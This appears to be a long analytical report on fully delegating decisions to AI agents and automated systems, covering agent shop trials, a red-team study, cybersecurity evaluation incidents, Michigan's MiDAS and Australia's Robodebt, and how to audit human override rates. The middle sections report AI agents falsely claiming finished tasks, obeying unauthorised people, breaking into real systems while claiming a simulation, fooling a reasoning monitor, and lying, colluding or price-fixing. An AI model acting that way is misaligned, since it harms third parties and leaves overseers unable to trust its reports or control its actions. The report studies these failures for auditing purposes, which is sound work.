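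Anthropic also added a second agent to manage the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. An office that replaces its human reviewers with a second copy of the same model may therefore gain little protection.

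People still prevented some mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. It had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. The better results therefore came from an agent working under review, and full delegation might have produced worse ones.

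In December 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ran out of money after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

By June 2026, the office shop had improved a lot, according to Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs has an interest in that conclusion, since it now offers other businesses a platform for running themselves with agents. Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to mislead a newer agent, Vendo, while it bought supplies for a conference. Vendo refused their improper requests, including one backed by a forged letter. But when dozens of orders arrived at once, it lost track of several, recorded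 items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

Agents have had more trouble running larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened as a stress test, giving a Claude-based agent $100,000 and two human employees. By September 2026 the balance had fallen to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes local reporting. New shops often lose money, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager, so the loss alone is weak evidence of how well the agent managed. The employees' experience is more informative, since one clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored its instructions, for example when following them would have left the sales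 floor unattended.

Workers also limited the damage at a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff told the agent they had no stove, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Removing human managers therefore doesn't remove all human judgement as long as people do the physical work.

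Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, came closer to full delegation. Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees, who could not intervene or approve the deals, though a market among colleagues is a mild test. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time to compare different models, and real goods were exchanged in only one of them.

### Two weeks of trying to break agents

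*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harsher test. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers interacted with six agents and tried to make them fail. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, persistent memory and broad control over their own virtual computers, which the researchers kept separate from personal machines.

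The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged systems and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe habits also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

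False reports of success are a particular problem under full delegation, because an office without reviewers may have only the agent's account of its work. Vendo's purchase records had the same fault. An auditor should check the bank account, the files or the stockroom directly, and count a false report as a failure separate from the unfinished task.

Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses, and a single example can be enough to show one. They did not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use, and they describe some attempts that the agents resisted. The agents also did not work entirely alone. People started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. In DelegationBench, by contrast, models seldom asked once they had a task. The difference may come from the kind of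 work, since setting up an email account involves more obstacles than a short task with ready-made tools.

### Simulations connected to real systems

Models may act differently when they interpret a situation as a test. If a model behaves well because it suspects an audit, it will look safer than it is. Harmful behavior in a test may also overstate the danger in real use if the model acted that way because it treated the victims as imaginary, unless it also mistakes real work for a simulation.

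Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 30 percent of cases that it treats as simulated and 1 percent of those that it treats as real. If it mistakes 5 percent of its real cases for simulations, its overall rate of harm is

0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 2.5 percent.

A simulated test might measure the 30 percent accurately without revealing either of the other two figures.

In 2026, several tests reached real systems by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes exercises in which Claude models had to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that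 its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values or judgement, because the models had been given false information. It revised this view in September after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. Anthropic now attributes the models' behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

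The September assessment reran the models from various points in the original incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while publishing harmful software that 15 real systems then installed. When its surroundings looked more real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

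In the most encouraging case, an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic treated this as a reason for cautious optimism in July, but the model continued in most of the reruns. A single run was misleading here, as it was in the nuclear scenarios.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards on its public products, and most of those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. But one kind of automated monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. An office that uses software to supervise its agents should therefore let that software check the facts independently.

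Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error does not explain every incident.

### Newer models and provoked failures

These trials may exaggerate the danger because researchers designed them to produce failures. The harshest fishery could not feed all its members, and Shapira and colleagues recruited people to break the agents. Similarly, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that the cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if nobody had prompted the models to attack something. This is a good reason to doubt that the models were pursuing their own goals, and Anthropic found no sign that they were. It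 is less reassuring about delegation, because every delegated agent follows someone's instructions and can take them too far.

The objection is strongest when the results are used as failure rates. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Neither figure predicts how often an agent in an office would do harm, because the first includes many runs in which the model had no opportunity to reach a real system, and the second comes from a situation researchers chose to recreate because it had already gone wrong.

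Models are also improving quickly. In the same recreation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means for real systems. Vendo resisted the kind of pressure that had bankrupted the newsroom's vending machine six months earlier. The nuclear benchmark and the fishery study used models that developers have since replaced, so their exact percentages may be out of date.

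More capable models can still fail. The early shopkeeper lost money because it was too eager to please. Claude Opus 5 made record profits in a simulation, partly by lying and colluding. In a business test described in the September assessment, Claude Fable 5 justified joining in price-fixing after calling it unethical. An auditor who only repeated the tests that older models failed could miss these newer problems.

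Petersson suggests that companies let an AI agent run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This would test the agent on ordinary work not designed to provoke it. But once the agent's decisions differed from the staff's, the company could only guess how customers and suppliers would have responded to them. The agent might also behave differently if it could tell that its decisions had no effect.

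## Records of systems that decided alone

Two governments have removed human reviewers from real decisions about benefits, creating conditions that no simulation or small trial can fully reproduce. Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. Australia raised debts against welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019 under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Investigators later re-examined both, so auditors can study which tests would have predicted the failures. Neither case was full delegation in the strict sense, because people could still appeal, at least formally, but the software's output became the decision for tens of thousands of people.

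### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into fraud

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency wrote and a contractor programmed. It did not learn from data. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five of the people accused of fraud, describes how a claim could become a fraud finding without any staff involvement.

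MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with those claimants reported. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online or 14 by post. If no reply came, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that the error was unintentional. The software could not judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake. It usually issued its findings at night and then sent the notices. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded the money, and the state could then take it from tax refunds and wages.

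Many people had ordinary reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming. Some had moved, and others no longer checked their online accounts with the agency. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an earlier ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the plaintiffs also alleged that some questionnaires were never sent. Claimants also received two confusing notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained that they could appeal late for a good reason.

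The penalty for fraud was up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire that MiDAS had posted to her online account, and the agency demanded $7,095 in past benefits plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

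Missing notices do not explain every case. In the 2023 appeal ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the judges found that the agency had sent all four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices. The notices gave them 30 days to protest, and the state took no money until months or years later. The court held that two supervisors were immune from the lawsuit because they had broken no clearly established law. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and its finding that they were sent covers only those four people.

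MiDAS also made decisions without documents the agency already had. In Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the Detroit Free Press describes internal records and appeal decisions it obtained. Staff scanned faxed forms into a separate system that MiDAS could not read, and some older records apparently did not survive the move from the previous computer. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported that he quit his job, but MiDAS issued a fraud finding against him. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014 and blamed a glitch in the new system. The agency let MiDAS keep issuing fraud findings on its own for another 15 months.

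### What the error rates measure

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they seem to conflict because they cover different cases.

| Share overturned | Cases |
|---|---|
| 92% | Fraud findings that claimants appealed |
| 93% | 22,427 computer-only findings in the first review |
| 85% | 40,195 computer-only findings in the final review |
| 47.5% | 14,454 findings with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 |
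| 44% | 22,589 findings with some staff involvement in the final review |
| 70% | All 62,784 findings in the final review |

The 92 percent comes from the state auditor, who found that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that reached them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The figure may overstate the error rate across all fraud findings, since people with strong evidence are probably more likely to appeal.

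The 93 percent comes from a first batch of 22,427 computer-only cases. The plaintiffs credited it to the auditor, but the Small Business Association of Michigan attributes it to the agency's own initial review. The agency then reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). If the 40,195 cases include the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 75 percent of the others, so the first batch was worse than the rest.

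The 93 percent figure is still the best known, and writers often apply it too widely. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean at least 55,800 were wrong, but the final review overturned 43,928. For findings the computer made alone, 85 percent is the better figure because it covers far more cases.

In most of the final review's reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The interim report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down the reversals in cases with staff involvement. Only 5 percent involved no overpayment. In 72 percent, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a three-month quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency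 reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. The agency could therefore reverse a finding for lack of proof even if the claimant had worked while claiming.

The 85 percent is the share of computer-only fraud findings that the agency itself could not defend. That is enough to show that the software was unfit to determine fraud, because the fourfold penalty depended on intent. The figure does not measure how well MiDAS detected overpayments.

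The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency kept the automated system, MiDAS, after 2015 but had staff make the fraud decisions.

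### Why 93 and 47.5 percent do not measure what staff added

By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings involving staff that it had reviewed, or 48 percent, compared with 93 percent for computer-only findings. This suggests that involving staff halved the error rate. The final figures, 44 percent with staff and 85 percent without, suggest the same.

But staff involvement could mean very little. When staff decided cases, they used the same logic trees, which required a fraud finding if the claimant did not reply. A staff member opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, and the computer completed them. The agency's witness still attributed the findings to an examiner.

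The agency also did not assign cases to staff at random. MiDAS referred some to an investigator, and nobody has shown that these cases resembled the ones it decided alone. If investigators received the more suspicious cases, their findings would have held up more often even if their review did not improve the decisions.

The reviews also covered only fraud findings, so they omit any flagged claimant whom staff cleared. As a hypothetical example, suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 claims, 70 of them fraudulent, and finds fraud in all 1,000. It is wrong in 930 cases, or 93 percent. Staff then receive 1,000 similar claims, clear 867 honest people and find fraud in the other 133 cases. They are wrong in 63 of those, or about 47 percent, and the reviews would omit the 867 people they correctly cleared.

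Suppose instead that staff receive 1,000 claims, 525 of them fraudulent, and find fraud in every one. They are wrong in 475 cases, or 47.5 percent, and have prevented no false accusations. The two error rates are therefore compatible with staff having prevented anywhere from 0 to 867 false accusations per 1,000 claims. To narrow that range, an auditor would need records of which claims staff cleared and how the agency chose which claims to send to staff.

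CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Such a review might have caught records that the software could not read, but it would have discouraged examiners from acting on their doubts.

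### How Robodebt raised its debts

Before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services used mismatches between tax and welfare records to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer examined each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview in which the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, described how the department replaced this process.

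The new scheme initially covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The department sent recipients a letter with the income their employer had reported and told them to explain the difference online. If they did not, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the two-week periods in which the person had supposedly worked. It then compared the result with the income the person had declared, raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website.

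Replying did not always help. Some people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. The website sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name was written in two different ways.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

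The commission concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But when the department removed the officers, it also stopped requiring evidence of what people earned in each fortnight. A 2015 version of the scheme that used staff instead of the website also raised debts from the tax figures when people did not reply. Officers who had to follow the averaging rule would have made many of the same mistakes, much as Michigan's examiners did with the logic trees. The old process was better partly because officers could ask for payslips.

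The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and it paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

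About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily (2026). They can choose either an individual assessment or a fixed payment, which is A$1,000 or A$1,750 depending on whether the government took money from them. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

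News reports often put the total cost of Robodebt at A$2.4 billion. The breakdown in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* shows that this includes all the cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government had never collected. The refunds and settlements therefore come to about A$1.4 billion.

### The assumption that earnings are even

Both systems calculated income as if people earned the same amount in every part of a period. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the next 13. She correctly declares that she earned nothing while on benefits. The tax record shows $13,000 for the year, which the software converts to $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $6,500 (13 × $500) while on benefits.

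Her supposed debt is smaller than that, because a benefit usually falls by only part of extra income. If it fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all. A 10 percent penalty would bring the supposed debt to $2,860, although she owes nothing.

More generally, if someone earns *w* in each of *n* fortnights and claims benefits in the rest of the year, the income she appears to have hidden is

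*w* × *n* × (26 − *n*) / 26.

The error from averaging annual income across fortnights is zero for someone who works all year or not at all, and highest for someone who works half the year. A person who earns $1,000 a fortnight for 20 fortnights and claims benefits for the other 6 appears to have hidden about $4,600 of income. The method is therefore accurate for people in steady work, who seldom need benefits, and least accurate for those who move between work and benefits.

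The errors also do not cancel out, because people tend to claim in the fortnights when they earn least, and a yearly average usually overstates their income in those fortnights. A researcher who prepared a report for the Royal Commission explains in The Conversation that students are especially at risk, because the academic year does not line up with the Australian tax year.

Michigan averaged earnings over a quarter instead of a year, which changed who was at risk. A worker whose job ended on the last day of a quarter would have no false income in the next one. But someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's seven remaining weeks, or about $3,200 in total. If the agency treated $2,100 of benefits from those weeks as a fraudulent overpayment, it would demand $10,500, which includes repayment and the fourfold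 penalty.

### Which tests would have caught it

The simplest test is the worked example above, which takes a few minutes and needs no data. An example like this proves that the rule can create false debts, but it cannot show how many. Advocacy groups could have supplied many more examples, in line with the proposal that affected people choose some of the test cases, but the Royal Commission found that the department had consulted no outside body with an interest in welfare.

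A replay could have produced that number. The department could have drawn a random sample of the 866,857 mismatches, calculated each debt by averaging, sent no letters, and compared the results with payslips from employers. This is easier than replaying bail decisions, because a payslip shows what someone earned in a past fortnight.

Such a test need not be large. If half of the averaged debts were false, the chance of finding none in 20 random files would be about one in a million (0.5²⁰). A sample of 400 would measure the rate of false debts to within about 5 percentage points. If each file took a full day, one officer could check the sample in 400 working days, or less than two years. The department expected its first reviews to save A$1.1 billion.

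Some employers would have closed or refused to help, so the auditor might have to report bounds. Suppose payslips turn up for 300 of the 400 people and show that 180 of the debts are false. Between 180 and 280 of the 400 debts (45 to 70 percent) would then be false. Even the lower figure would be a good reason to delay the launch.

Testing the averaging rule on the department's old files would have taken less work, but the results would have been more misleading. Officers had already established the true debts in many of the files, so an analyst could have run the test within weeks. But the department had picked the files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment, so the test would have made the scheme look more accurate and more profitable than it was. The planners made a similar mistake when they assumed that hundreds of thousands of unreviewed mismatches must contain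 many more debts.

The department had also run pilots in 2015 but did not use the results. Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact. If the same share replied in the full scheme, about 520,000 of the 866,857 reviews would end with the software averaging the income of someone who had never responded. The department could have made this estimate without further testing. Even this figure would have been too low, because it leaves out people who replied and confirmed the annual figure.

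Testing how the organisation would cope might also have exposed the financial problem. The department went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week and expected the website to handle most of the replies. The website failed, and the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, which was one reason it could not achieve the planned savings. In Michigan, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), although the backlog had started before MiDAS.

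Both systems would probably have passed other tests. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt's rules and concluded that it raised accurate debts based on the available information. The software applied its rules, but the rules did not match the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A test that takes its correct answers from the agency's own rules cannot detect this kind of mismatch.

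A search for the worst-affected subgroup could also have missed the problem if it used only the data that the software received. Tax records gave a total for each job and often listed the whole financial year as the period of work. An auditor could not tell from these records whether someone had worked for six months or had worked all year at half the pay rate, and would have needed payslips or interviews to find the worst-affected group.

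Michigan would have needed a few more checks. The agency could have traced a hypothetical honest claimant who never received the questionnaire through the logic tree, which ended in a fraud finding. It could also have faxed in a form and checked whether MiDAS took it into account. A replay on complete, clean records would have missed the problem with faxed forms, because missing documents were part of that problem.

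The right test is easy to pick once the fault is known, but an auditor in 2015 might have worried about hacking or biased models and never thought about irregular earnings. The random sample is the strongest candidate because it compares the debts the software calculated with what people actually owed, and so would have revealed false debts whatever their cause.

A test result might still not have stopped either launch. Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Tribunal members later set aside individual debts on the same legal ground. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the method. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish the decisions.

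The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies proposing such a scheme document their assumptions and give them to the Department of Finance, which could then test them. It also recommended that the government let independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions, and consider giving an outside body the power to audit them. These steps would make an unwelcome test result harder to ignore, though officials could still leave an assumption out of the documents, as they did with averaging.

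### Why the records contain mostly failures

MiDAS and Robodebt are well documented because they went badly wrong. Claimants sued, journalists requested internal records and governments ordered reviews. People have little reason to investigate a system that makes thousands of correct decisions, so its record may be a few lines in an annual report.

This bias can greatly distort estimates of how often full delegation fails. Suppose that 100 agencies let software decide alone and that 10 of the systems fail badly. Investigators examine 8 of the 10 failures and 2 of the 90 systems that work. Someone who relies on those investigations would estimate a failure rate of 80 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. The two cases can therefore show how a failure develops and which tests might detect it, but they are almost no help in estimating how common such failures are.

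A lack of scandal is weak evidence of success. People the software wrongly refuses may give up without complaining, and people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour. MiDAS paid Gregory Saltzman for months although he had not met the requirement to register for work. The mistake came to light because the agency later accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties.

Waymo's driverless cars operate under full delegation and have a good documented record. A comparison with human drivers found that the cars had far fewer serious crashes, and it avoids much of the bias because researchers counted miles as well as crashes. But Waymo published the comparison itself, and driving is very different from judging a benefit claim, so the result cannot show that full delegation would work as well in a benefits office.

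A benefits agency could produce a comparable figure by having staff redo a few hundred randomly chosen decisions each year. The sample would have to include approvals and refusals as well as fraud findings. Michigan's reviews covered tens of thousands of cases, but because they started from the fraud findings, they could not show how many frauds MiDAS had missed or how many honest claimants it had not accused.

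## How often human reviewers change the result

Full delegation is an extreme scenario only if reviewers now change many decisions. In Michigan, staff who handled fraud cases followed the same logic trees as MiDAS, so removing them might have changed little. An auditor can estimate how far an office is from full delegation by measuring its override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change.

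For yes-or-no decisions, this rate limits how much the reviewers' removal can change the error rate. If reviewers override a share *v* of outputs, and a share *q* of those overrides are right, removing the reviewers raises the error rate by

*v*(2*q* − 1).

Removing human reviewers changes the error rate by the difference between their correct and mistaken overrides, since each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error. In a hypothetical benefits office, the software is right about 94 percent of claims, and caseworkers override 52 of 1,000 outputs. They are right 30 times and wrong 22 times, so removing them raises the error rate by 0.8 percentage points. Even if all 52 overrides had been correct, the increase would have been only 5.2 points.

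The limit assumes that reviewers affect results only by overriding outputs, but some also correct the data before the software runs or choose which cases it processes. The limit also applies only under conditions like those in which the office measured the override rate. If a data feed later fails, careful reviewers may override far more outputs.

### Counting overrides

To measure how often reviewers change the result, an office has to record both the software's original output and the final decision. It also has to choose what to divide by. Suppose software screens 10,000 claims and flags 500, and reviewers clear 100 of the 500. They have overridden 20 percent of the flags but only 1 percent of all outputs. If nobody opens the other 9,500 files, the 20 percent is a better measure of how reviewers treat the outputs they see.

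The office should also count overrides separately for each kind of output. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns credit scores that the German company SCHUFA sells to lenders. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Suppose a bank lends to 2 of 200 applicants with low scores and refuses 160 of 800 with high scores. It overrides only 1 percent of the low scores, but its overall override rate of about 16 percent suggests active review.

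An override rate also differs from the rate at which reviewers would disagree with the software without seeing its output. An auditor can measure the second rate by asking reviewers to decide before they see the output. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the score in 30 percent of cases without seeing it, and 5.6 percentage points less often after seeing it. A much larger drop would suggest that reviewers were deferring to the software, although they might also be learning from it.

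Full delegation is a drastic change where people largely decide for themselves, as workers did in the Colorado child-protection trial, and a smaller one where they defer to the software. Accounts of deployed systems often describe deference without saying how often it happens. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to assess the risk of reoffending. It reports that officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and it gives no rate. "Frequently" could mean 70 percent of cases or 99, and full delegation would change far more decisions at 70 percent.

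### What a low rate can mean

Reviewers may rarely override software because it is usually right or because they are not checking its decisions. Automation bias can produce the same low override rate as excellent software.

Even a plausible override rate is weak evidence of careful review. Suppose software makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A perfect reviewer would override those 200, a rate of 2 percent. A reviewer who picked 200 decisions at random would have the same rate, but would correct about 4 mistakes and create about 196 new ones. For the same reason, if a manager sets a target for overrides, reviewers may meet it without checking decisions carefully.

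An auditor can learn more by planting files with known errors among the ordinary ones and intercepting the decisions on the planted files before they reach anyone. Suppose two offices each override 0.5 percent of ordinary outputs, but reviewers catch 25 of 100 planted errors in the first office and 5 of 100 in the second. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers override only mistakes, the software is wrong in about 2 percent of cases in the first office (0.5 / 0.25) and 10 percent in the second (0.5 / 0.05).

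Removing the reviewers would add half a percentage point to the error rate in either office. Both offices are therefore close to full delegation now, but the second already lets through errors in 9.5 percent of its cases. A low override rate can show that an office is close to this supposed worst case, but not whether full delegation is harmful.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how approval could become routine in a military headquarters. In its illustrative scenario, a system continually reassigns tasks as the condition of military units changes. The system's speed, not the number of staff, determines how many recommendations each officer has to check, so officers have the least time for each one when operations are most intense. An officer who has eight minutes for each recommendation when there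 are 60 in a shift would have 30 seconds for each if there were 960.

Approval rates rise as the system becomes more reliable, but also as approval becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues conclude that when officers approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. They recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons for them. Their scenario contains no measured rates, but they cite research that found operators of other automated systems pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable and recover less well when it fails. If the same is true here, the reviewers of a very reliable system may be least prepared for the cases where an office most needs them.

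### Withholding doubtful predictions

One way to limit automation bias is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, separately or together, and the clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each of the three.

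Each clinician completed three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, they withheld doubtful predictions and instead showed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld some correct ones because no real filter would be perfect. These made up about 11 percent of those withheld.

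The table shows the results for the conditions on which the AI's predictions were doubtful.

| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians were clearly less accurate when they saw the doubtful predictions. About nine in ten of those predictions were wrong, so clinicians usually had to go against the AI to be correct, and they did so only about half the time. Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55 versus 62 percent, was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

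When the model gave no output, the clinicians may have taken this to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was small and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

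Developers often simulate a system that refers doubtful cases to people by assuming that those people will decide as well as they do without AI. Under that assumption, these clinicians would have missed 31 percent of needed treatments, but they actually missed 42 percent. A full-delegation test that uses such a simulation as its baseline exaggerates the harm of removing the reviewers, because the simulation makes human review look better than it is.

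The clinicians were answering an online survey and might have been more careful with real patients. They always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from the baseline. The experiment measured accuracy on cases chosen to include many wrong predictions, so it cannot show how often clinicians override an AI in ordinary work.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

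The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers. The first two in the table concern the technology, the next seven concern how people and systems interact, and the last three concern the reviewers themselves.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot missed a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
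| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence people's judgement | Wrong AI suggestions made 27 radiologists less accurate |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Durham police often followed the reoffending tool |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | The UK exam regulator's advisory group could not change its 2020 grading algorithm |
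| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override flight software |
| Reviewers have adequate means to override | Polish job advisers had heavy workloads and unclear rules |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice made clinicians less accurate |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
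| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a tool that scores the risk of partner violence |
| Reviewers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching a television show before a fatal crash in 2018 |
| Reviewers have suitable aims | Robodebt staff put the volume of debts ahead of accuracy |

These examples show how oversight can fail, but not how often, because the EDPS chose them to illustrate failure. The last example describes Robodebt staff as formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but Australia's Royal Commission found that the department had removed officers from the process. Pressure to raise debts may have affected the staff who remained, but many debts had no reviewer to influence.

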